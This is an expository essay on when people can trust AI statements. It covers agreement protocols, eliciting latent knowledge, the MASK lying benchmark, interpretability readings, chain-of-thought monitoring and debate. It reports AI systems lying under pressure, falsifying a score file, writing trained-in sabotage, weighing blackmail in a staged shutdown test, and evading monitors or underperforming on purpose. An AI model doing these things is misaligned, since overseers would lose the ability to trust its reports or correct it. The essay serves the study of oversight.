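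To see why, suppose the last speaker said p and the next speaker says q. The next speaker has taken p into account, so if you knew only these two numbers, your estimate of X should be q. It follows that

E[(X − p)²] − E[(X − q)²] = E[(q − p)²].

The mean squared error falls by the average squared change in the estimate. If p and q differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the error falls by more than δε². The error is between 0 and 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. For agreement to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, the limit is 1,000 messages. Aaronson shows that a bound of the same order holds even if each message is two bits long.

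Two people can agree after little conversation because agreement is a weak requirement. In the two-bit example, they agree without any conversation. Calculating an arbitrary function of their combined knowledge, even roughly, would generally require a conversation whose length grows with the amount they know.

Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90%. If they share a prior and trust each other, Alice must expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, because Bob now knows her estimate. The result is surprising because most people in Alice's position would expect him to move only to 10% or 15%.

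Aaronson's bound assumes that the parties share a prior, report honestly, and each know what the other would say in every possible world. It also doesn't count the computation needed for each estimate. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets parties with limited computing power imitate perfect reasoners, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the tolerances above, that exponent is on the order of a billion. He acknowledges that the procedure isn't practical.

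### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

The argument about falling errors assumes only one thing about the speakers, which is that each new prediction is right on average, given that prediction and the one before it. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) turns this assumption into a condition called conversation calibration. A meets the condition if the outcome averages y over the occasions when you said z and A then replied y. Here z, your latest prediction, is the extra information I.

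In their protocol, a person and a model consider a new case each day. They take turns stating predictions until the predictions are within ε of each other, and then both learn the outcome. If both are conversation calibrated, then over enough days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on at least a fraction 1 − δ of days. This bound matches Aaronson's without requiring either party to have a prior. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's initial ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

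You can check the condition against a record of predictions and outcomes. If predictions are multiples of 10%, each round has 121 possible pairs, so a long record will contain many examples of the common ones. A perfect Bayesian would be calibrated given the whole conversation, but nobody could check that directly, because ten rounds allow about 26 billion different conversations.

Collina and colleagues also show how to convert any existing model into one that approximately satisfies the condition, whoever it talks to. The person has to satisfy it too, and no algorithm can ensure that. A doctor who always defers to the model, even when her own examination should have changed the prediction, might not satisfy it.

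People may find it easier to suggest actions than to state probabilities. The doctor and the model can each name the treatment they currently think best, and stop when each thinks the other's choice is within ε of the best. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 with the tolerances used earlier. The calibration condition is now that predictions must be right on average given the two treatments most recently named.

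### When agreement does pool information

The two parties in the two-bit example are conversation calibrated, so calibration alone can't guarantee that they will use everything they know. *Collaborative Prediction* adds a "weak learning" condition that can. If some rule that uses both parties' information does better than always guessing the average, then some rule that uses only one party's information must also do better than the average, even if only slightly. This condition has to hold for every distribution of the data.

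The two-bit example doesn't meet this condition, because a rule that uses both bits can predict X perfectly but neither bit is any use by itself. The condition does hold for linear rules, which multiply each piece of information by a fixed weight and add up the results. Collina and colleagues prove that if each party also makes the best use of its own information at every round, the final predictions will be about as accurate, over many cases, as the best linear rule for the combined information. This is consistent with the two-bit example, where the best linear rule always predicts 1/2.

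Even when linear rules are best, the parties may have to talk. Suppose A reads a gauge that shows the true value plus an error, and you have measured the error but can't see the gauge. The value and the error are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the gauge shows 3, A estimates the value as 1.5, while you estimate 0 whatever the error is. Nobody who had only these two estimates could recover the true value. But once you hear 1.5, you know the gauge shows 3, so you can subtract the error to get the true value, and A can then adopt your answer. Collina and colleagues prove more generally that combining the two parties' first predictions is sometimes not enough.

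They also prove that for any sets of rules that fail the weak learning condition, there are cases in which neither party can improve the shared predictions, though a rule using both parties' information could. A later paper, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), shows that the condition is restrictive because it implies that a fixed amount of communication is enough for the parties to choose well, however much they know. When they need to communicate more than that, the value of agreeing on an action can fall exponentially.

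### Probabilities, actions and language models

Agreeing on actions takes fewer rounds, but it can also lose information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, analyse a problem in which exchanging probabilities reveals everything the parties need, while exchanging actions stalls after the first message. Suppose you and A must decide whether to launch a product. Three facts, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the chance that launching is the right decision is

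0.5 + 0.2b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.1b₁b₂b₃.

You know the first and third facts, and A knows the second. If their values are +1, −1 and +1, the conversation goes as follows.

| Speaker | Exchanging probabilities | Exchanging actions |
|---|---|---|
| You | 70% | Launch |
| A | 55% | Launch |
| You | 45% | Launch |

You can infer from A's 55% that the second fact is −1, because A would otherwise have said 85%. But A would recommend launching in either case, so if you hear only its recommendation, you learn nothing about the second fact and agree to launch when you shouldn't. Across all combinations of the three facts, parties who exchange only recommended actions make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

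Shi and colleagues then tested pairs of language-model agents on small mazes. Each agent could see half of the maze, and they took turns suggesting the next move. With GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, agents that stated probabilities did no better than agents that just named a move, and with GPT-4.1-mini they did only slightly better.

The researchers used 100 other mazes to fit a correction that adjusts each stated prediction based on the previous one. After four rounds, agents that exchanged corrected predictions solved at least twice as many mazes, on average, as agents that exchanged the original ones. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any prediction favouring up or left did about as well as the fitted correction for GPT-5.4-nano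 and slightly worse for GPT-5.

Sharing reasons worked badly in the mazes, though it was the obvious solution in the two-bit example. Reasons help only if the listener can use them, and a single number is sometimes easier to use. When agents passed on their full responses, including their reasoning, the two models tested solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when it saw each maze whole.

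### Many agents and many objectives

Training an AI system usually involves more than two parties and more than one question. Human raters and AI systems might all score a model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and respect for privacy. Aran Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as agreement among N agents about M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of a task's D possible states. The agents have their own evidence and priors. They succeed if, for every objective, each pair of agents ends up with expected scores within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ.

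Nayebi proves lower bounds on how much the parties must communicate in the worst case, even if they are honest and have unlimited computing power. The table leaves out constant factors, and ν measures how far apart the priors are.

| Kind of conversation | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Any | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Ends with beliefs substantially closer together than the priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| First builds a common prior, using messages that each carry limited evidence | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

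Going from 5 objectives to 500 multiplies the first bound by 100, and going from 2 agents to 10 multiplies it by 25. Greater precision raises it much less, since tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. The last bound is the most worrying because D can be enormous. A task described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states.

Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems rather than try to encode all human values, and that they should concentrate oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. Both suggestions are sensible, but the bounds only partly support them. The bounds show only that some objectives and priors require this much communication, and real values may have structure that makes agreement easier. Communication that grows in proportion to the number of objectives is also manageable unless that number is huge.

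Agents with limited computing power could take much longer to agree. Nayebi calculates that two such agents with a common prior and very loose tolerances could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. But this figure is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that every method would be so slow.

Nayebi gives a separate lower bound for agents that learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling. If two priors differ by only about one part in a million, the agents may need around a million samples before they can start talking. Nayebi argues from this that reward hacking, in which an AI system gets high scores without doing what people wanted, is inevitable in large tasks. The result shows that overseers who rely on random samples will miss rare states, but the conclusion about reward hacking also assumes that the AI system will find and exploit those states, as the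 coding agent did with its tests. An overseer with a critic who could point to the rare states wouldn't have to find them by chance, and Nayebi recommends deliberately searching for them.

Agents can also agree without being aligned. Nayebi's criterion requires only that the agents' estimates be close. People and AI systems would satisfy it if they all made the same mistake, or if the AI systems talked the people out of correct views. In debate, by contrast, the AI systems have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes to a judge.

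### Parties who don't share a prior

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply without a shared prior. If you start out thinking that a plan has a 90% chance of success, A starts out at 50%, and neither of you has any further evidence, you can both repeat those numbers forever without agreeing. Even two people are unlikely to share a prior, and an early version of Nayebi's paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), argues that you can't expect an AI system to share one with every person it deals with.

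Some theorists have defended the assumption. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann observed that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he didn't think this evidence was conclusive, since each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning.

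Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If the cause was their schooling, they had the same prior before they went to school, so the difference came from their experiences. If the cause was their genes, you might wonder why you should trust an opinion that you would have rejected if you had been born with different genes.

This is a good reason to be less sure of your own prior. It is less helpful for reaching agreement with an AI system, because it doesn't show which prior either of you should adopt. In Nayebi's model, agents with different priors can find a common prior by exchanging messages, but the number of messages his method needs grows in proportion to D.

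Calibration is a more practical answer. If A's predictions have been right on average, given what you had just said, you can rely on them without knowing A's prior. But you need to know the outcomes to check this, and a reviewer may never learn whether an AI system's legal advice was sound, whereas a doctor usually finds out whether a patient recovered.

You also have to assume that new cases resemble the old ones. The correction for the maze agents is based on up and left usually being wrong. In a maze that ran from the bottom right to the top left, those moves would usually be correct, and the correction would make the agents' predictions worse.

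## A system whose statements may differ from its internal beliefs

Suppose the company uses an AI legal adviser. Courts have ruled on 100 contract clauses that it assessed, and it was right about every one. It now says a new clause is enforceable, but no court is likely to rule on it. To decide whether to believe the adviser, you need to know whether it says what it believes when nobody can check, and you can't learn that from its record.

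### Two explanations for a perfect record

An adviser might always tell the truth, or it might tell the truth only where you can check. Under either hypothesis, 100 checked answers are certain to be correct, so seeing them doesn't change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. If you initially thought the first was twice as likely as the second, you should still think so, even after another thousand correct answers.

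Suppose that, without advice, you would give the new clause a 50% chance of being enforceable, and that a selective adviser calls every untestable clause enforceable.

| Prior odds that the adviser always speaks truly | Chance that it does, after 100 correct answers | Chance that it does, after it calls the new clause enforceable | Your estimate that the clause is enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 50% | 75% |
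| 1 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 67% |

Twelve such clauses can illustrate the first row. In eight cases the adviser always speaks truly, so it correctly calls four clauses enforceable. In the other four it is selective and calls all four enforceable, though only two are. Six of the eight clauses it calls enforceable therefore are, or 75%. Only four of those eight statements come from a truthful adviser, so hearing one should also lower your probability that the adviser is truthful, from two thirds to one half.

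The 100 checks still rule out carelessness, because an adviser with a 90% chance of being right about each clause would get all 100 right in only about one of every 38,000 attempts.

Christiano illustrates this problem with the mathematician Ramanujan. Suppose his intuitions are right whenever someone can prove or disprove them, but they also support claims that nobody can verify. Christiano argues that you can trust those claims too, as long as "his intuitions are true" had a higher prior than "his intuitions are true just where I can check". A critic objected that the second hypothesis might still have a probability of almost 50%, which seems unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgments. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and added that false statements in unchecked cases are probably not catastrophic unless the system is actively working towards a harmful result.

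One reason to give the first hypothesis a higher prior is its simplicity. If describing the exception for unchecked cases takes ten more binary digits, a prior that halves with each digit favours the first hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. This argument is good for a rule of thumb, which can't distinguish the cases you can check from those you can't. It is much weaker for a system that pursues a goal and benefits from your trust, because the exception then follows from the goal. Christiano accepts that this is the hard case. An overseer can dominate such a system only by knowing about the reasoning that its answers don't reveal. He thinks this requires knowing what facts the system "knows", but not understanding everything it does.

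How much the remaining doubts compound depends on whether they are independent. Iterated amplification trains a new model in every round. If each of ten models independently has a one in three chance of being selective, the chance that all ten speak truly is only 1.7%. If each model's chance of being selective is one in a hundred, the chance that all ten speak truly is 90%. But the doubt doesn't compound if you use a single model ten times. If that model has a one in three chance of being selective, the chance that it always speaks truly is still two in three.

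### A reporter that says what a human would believe

Even a system that isn't trying to deceive anyone could learn to tell the truth only where people can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The AI system operating the vault contains a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Those actions might keep the diamond safe, or they might let a thief take it while the camera shows a picture of a diamond.

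To predict that picture, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope its answers will also be honest in complicated ones.

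Let X be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't, and let A be the predictor. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. It states E_A[X].
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. It states E[X | video and actions], where E is the person's expectation.

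As in Friedl and colleagues' weather example, both reporters get perfect scores if people answer every training question correctly. If people mislabel ten of 1,000 questions, the human simulator copies the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 990, so training favours the wrong reporter.

Deferring to the human simulator just means deferring to the opinion you would have formed by watching the video yourself. That is harmless until the system's search, like the coding agent's, finds something you would overrate. If it finds a theft you wouldn't detect, the reporter's answer will be that the diamond is safe.

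More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than an AI system finds ways around them. They look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. To find one, they propose a method and then try to construct a situation in which it fails.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents, so its answers may vary less than a direct translator's. But a reporter could earn the reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. If people think there is a 1% chance of tampering, this reporter will announce tampering in about 1% of cases, whether or not it happened.

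Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, which is a reason to look for evidence inside the system.

### When an internal reading contradicts the statement

Suppose the coding agent states that a patch is a real fix, and on the strength of that statement you are 90% confident that it is. You also have a tool that reads the agent's internal activity, and the reading indicates that the agent represents the patch as fake. For now, assume that the agent is always right about its own patches. Let e be the tool's error rate, meaning the chance that it reads "fake" for a real fix, and also the chance that it reads "real" for a fake one. Bayes' rule gives

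new odds that the fix is real = old odds × e ÷ (1 − e).

| Error rate of the reading | Your estimate if you were 90% confident | Your estimate if you were 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 99% |

A flag from the tool should make you think the patch is probably fake only if the tool's error rate is lower than the probability you already gave to the statement being false. The less often an agent lies, the more accurate the tool has to be. For example, if 10 of 1,000 statements are false, a tool with a 5% error rate will flag about 59, of which only about 10 are false. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate the patch, but not enough to reject it outright.

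The agent may also be wrong about its own patch. If it misjudges one patch in five, and these mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, the tool's reading is wrong about the patch 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23% of the time. The reading then lowers your confidence from 90% to 73%, whereas it would lower it to 32% if the agent never misjudged its patches.

### What models say under pressure

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no obvious reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's statements about the same fact under two kinds of prompt. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for example by asking it to write publicity for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. Neutral prompts ask about the fact directly. The researchers asked the main neutral question three times and, for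 yes-or-no facts, added two related questions. They counted a lie only if the model's neutral answers were consistent and it contradicted them under pressure.

"The MASK Benchmark: Disentangling Honesty From Accuracy in AI Systems" reports tests of 30 models on 1,500 examples. In its results for ten well-known models, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that larger models deserved more trust.

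Instructing two small models to be honest reduced lying by 12 percentage points in one and 9 in the other. Adjusting their internal representations reduced it by 7 and 13 points, respectively, and neither method came close to eliminating it.

The benchmark makes errors too. Another language model interprets the answers, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. If you treated the remaining 13.6% as the error rate of a reading, that reading would lower your confidence in the coding agent's statement from 90% to 59%. As a second check, the researchers asked GPT-4o to drop its role and say whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases where the benchmark had classed it as clearly honest or lying.

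Newer models do much better. Scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, range from about 42% to 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% when it reasons before answering. But the score counts every case in which a model doesn't lie, including those where it avoids the question or has no consistent belief. Those make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% might state what it believes in only 61% to 71% of cases.

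Any test of this kind also misses false answers that stay the same, because it only compares two statements. The human simulator in the vault example would pass, since it would give the same mistaken answer with or without pressure. A legal adviser that lied consistently about every clause no court could test would pass too.

### Reading unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, introduces a way to read concepts that a model represents but doesn't write. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, its state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a state,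 they calculate

word scores = W × norm(J × h),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and W is the model's own rule for turning its final layer into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the state generally makes the model more likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this method the Jacobian lens.

A reading could be a by-product that has no effect on the answer, so the researchers also changed the states they were reading. In one test, they gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the reading, though not in the sentence. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so it was evidently using what they had read.

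Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes cases where the reading and the behaviour diverged:

- Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the reading as it typed the false figures.
- Researchers had deliberately trained another model to write subtly sabotaged code. On an ordinary coding request, the reading at the start of its response included "secretly" and "fraud". An unmodified model's reading contained nothing similar.
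- Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails in a staged test that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the reading before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

The blackmail result matters most for the track-record problem, because a secret test is the natural way to catch a selective adviser. Suppose you give the legal adviser five clauses that you know to be unenforceable but that look untestable, and it reports all five correctly. If a selective adviser could never recognise such a test, you could now be sure that yours is always truthful. But if a selective adviser would recognise each test four times in five, it would pass all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The odds that your adviser is always truthful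 would then rise from 2 to 1 to about 6 to 1, or 86% confidence. If a selective adviser always recognised the tests, you would learn nothing.

These examples show that the method can reveal something useful, but they don't provide the error rate required for the earlier calculation. To estimate it, you would have to know how often a word like "manipulation" appears when a model is behaving well. The word is also a common term for processing data, so it could appear near a data file for innocent reasons. The model was falsifying figures at the time, which makes the less innocent reading more plausible, but an overseer would want to use the method before knowing this.

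According to the paper, the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. It can read only concepts that match a single token, usually a word or part of one, although extensions can handle some phrases. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model's layers. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. A reading with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than a suspicious reading is of dishonesty.

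Developers can also change what the lens shows by training the model. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its readings even when nobody interrupted it, and its behaviour improved. Suppressing the internal patterns behind those words removed most of the improvement, so in this case the patterns helped cause it. But a developer who trained a model to produce reassuring readings would need to run a similar test each time before relying on them.

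### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it without special tools, but it may leave out some of what affected the answer. In another experiment with the lens, researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens readings.

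OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that written reasoning has become less useful for monitoring. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the company's monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded reasoning inside ordinary text. The company concludes that it needs auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

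Most of these findings come from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide what it was doing, so they show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

If those flags depend partly on written reasoning, the two findings are harder to separate. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 cases, while Astra received 45 flags. Astra misbehaved 50 times if the monitor still caught 90% of cases, but 100 times if it caught only 45%. In the second case, Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor detected less of it. The flag count alone can't rule this out, though OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests of whether Astra stays within its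 authorised scope.

Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts are concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal processing steps before producing any text. They worry more about future models than about Astra, because they fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

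### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Some researchers want to hand most AI safety research over to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes this as letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. People could check some of this work, such as code and short experiments, but they could not easily check whether an argument about a future system's safety was sound. The question is whether good behaviour on work that people can check justifies trusting AI systems with work that is hard to check.

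Supporters argue that it would be odd for a system's behaviour to change sharply when it starts work that people can't check, unless it had been faking good behaviour. They therefore want developers to concentrate on detecting such fakery. Supporters think people can trust a system at least as much as the human researchers it replaces if it isn't faking and it looks competent and safe in tests that resemble the real work.

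One critic imagines a funder that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find flaws in its thinking, but its judges always give the prize to an essay that reassures them. An AI system trained on those judgments will learn to reassure the judges too. The critic asks how the funder could train it to tell the judges they are wrong. The human simulator raises the same problem, except that here the trainers are mistaken about the whole subject.

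Supporters reply that developers should train systems to imitate how people improve their opinions rather than their current opinions. Developers would check whether a system responds to new evidence as the most reasonable people do, and then let it think for much longer than any person could. *Training AI to do alignment research* accepts that a lot could go wrong with this procedure and suggests a historical test. Developers could withhold all training data from after 2020, then see whether the system makes better forecasts than people or discovers important results that people found later.

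This is a better test than more questions of the old kind because it covers questions that nobody could have checked in 2020. It works for any claim that eventually comes true or false, including many business plans and strategic forecasts, but not for questions that never resolve, such as some philosophical ones. A system might also forecast well because its training rewarded accurate forecasts, yet reason badly about subjects where it never received such feedback.

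Another critic argues that systems can fail on new work without any deception. For example, a kind and well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy might make disastrous decisions without ever having faked kindness. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise requires both that the systems aren't scheming against people and that they are wise and effective on work that is messy, confusing and hard to check.

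That adds a third explanation for the legal adviser's perfect record. The adviser may always say what it believes, but have reliable beliefs only about the kinds of clause that courts have tested. Suppose the prior odds are 2 to 1 to 1 between an adviser that is right everywhere, one that is selectively dishonest and one that is honest but unreliable on untested clauses. After 100 correct answers, the chance that it is right everywhere is still 50%. Reading its beliefs perfectly could rule out selective dishonesty, but that would raise the chance only to 67%, because the adviser could still be honest but unreliable on untested clauses.

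Supporters hope to limit such failures by extending trust in small steps. A simulated researcher who can do three months of work would help create and test one who can do six months, and so on. Eight doublings would reach 64 years. If each step independently had a 10% chance of going wrong unnoticed, all eight would succeed only 43% of the time. Supporters answer that errors need not accumulate, because each generation can find and correct faults in the next. They acknowledge they don't know whether real systems would behave this way.

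The two sides also disagree about what to do if a test reveals deception. Suppose you have trained 100 systems, half of them deceptive, and your tool for reading their intentions has a 5% error rate. If you discard every system it flags, you will keep about 50, of which 95% are honest. If you instead retrain the flagged systems until the flags disappear, the deceptive ones may become honest, or they may learn to avoid detection. In the worst case, all 100 pass and half are still deceptive. Supporters suggest training against one detection tool and using another to check whether the deception is gone. Critics doubt that you could usually tell whether you had removed the deception or only the signal. The second tool would help only if systems that learned to evade the first had not also learned to evade it.

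## Debate judges and human raters assisted by AI

Even if nobody can reliably read an AI system's beliefs, people can judge what it says with help from other AI systems. The test for these judges, as for any adviser, is calibration, which means that claims they give probability y are true a fraction y of the time. Whether real judges pass this test depends largely on how they handle messages that someone else chose.

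### A judge who sees selected evidence

In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed how a sender can sway a perfectly rational judge without lying. They called this Bayesian persuasion. The sender chooses an investigation in advance and must report the result, whatever it is, so it can influence the judge only through its choice of investigation.

Suppose a company's reviewer receives 100 plans, of which 30 are sound, and approves any plan with at least a 50% chance of being sound. With no further evidence, she would reject them all. An AI adviser whose goal is to get plans approved gives every plan a test, chosen so that all 30 sound plans and 30 of the 70 unsound ones pass. The table compares a reviewer who knows how the adviser chose the test with one who thinks only sound plans can pass it.

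| | Knows the strategy | Doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after a pass | 50% | 100% |
| Share of passing plans that are sound | 50% | 50% |
| Average estimate over all 100 plans | 30% | 60% |
| Plans approved | 60 | 60 |

Both reviewers receive the same true messages, but the first is calibrated and the second is badly misled. The second could use the law of iterated expectations to discover her mistake, because she should have expected 30% of the plans to pass, and 60% did.

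Knowing the strategy doesn't help the first reviewer. If a sound plan earns $1 and an unsound one loses $1, she earns nothing overall from her 60 approvals, the same as if she had rejected every plan. She would do better to announce that she will approve only plans with at least an 80% chance of being sound. The adviser would then have to choose a test that at most 7 unsound plans could pass, and she would earn $23. The same announcement wouldn't help the second reviewer, because she is certain that any plan that passes is sound.

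### Persuasion and truth

Real judges don't know an AI system's strategy in this detail, and the system may be very good at changing their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

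The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that support this explanation, including one in which factual detail mattered more than personalised messages or larger models.

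A more persuasive AI system can leave people better or worse informed. Suppose a system argues for a randomly assigned side of many yes-or-no questions. If it convinces 80% of listeners when its side is true and 60% when its side is false, the people it convinces are right 57% of the time. A stronger persuader might convince 95% and 90%, and then they would be right only 51% of the time. But if it convinces 95% when its side is true and 30% when its side is false, they are right 76% of the time. The gap between the two rates is what matters for oversight, and a finding that AI systems persuade better than experts doesn't measure it.

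Still, the result means that a judge cannot safely assume that a speaker who produces many relevant facts is right if the speaker could produce as many for the other side.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is supposed to help the judge by adding a second AI system that has a reason to expose bad evidence. For example, the second system could tell the judge that the first system's test was too easy. But this works only if the second system can find the problem.

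*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers found rules to counter most of them. One trick was to use an ambiguous phrase and later claim to have meant something else. To counter it, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement, which wouldn't know which meaning had since become convenient.

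They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factorise. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and cites a standard test that can detect this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below that number and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factorise RSA-2048. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

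Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factorising the number. Failing to find a mistake is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, but little evidence for an argument whose mistake can only be found by factorising the number. They found no similar difference that a judge could use in the physics debates, where they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

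A debater can use a fairly general method to defend an answer. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, the debater will soon have assumed several false claims and can use them to prove almost anything. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so the opponent can't catch the debater hiding that knowledge.

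Checking steps at random helps only if many of them are flawed. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and before checking any, you think the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed.

| Steps checked, all correct | Chance it is sound, if a flawed argument has one bad step | Chance it is sound, if a flawed argument has 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.3% | 74% |
| 50 | 51.3% | 99.6% |
| 500 | 67% | Almost 100% |

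Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions can't be justified either way. An expert may be rightly 90% confident of something because of long experience, yet be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

A judge who often faces obfuscated arguments could stay calibrated by saying 50% each time, but would be as useless as the adviser who always predicted 1.5 heads.

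### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose different rules for debate. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to state probabilities and doesn't have to locate the flaw in the prover's argument.

1. The prover answers yes or no. The estimator states a probability that the right answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely this probability agrees with its answer.
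2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims that together settle it. It also says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the original question. If they differ from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover named the wrong direction, it pays the estimator.
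5. The prover picks one subclaim to examine more closely, and the process repeats from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. The prover gains or loses according to whether the estimator's probability for that claim was wrong in the direction the prover named.

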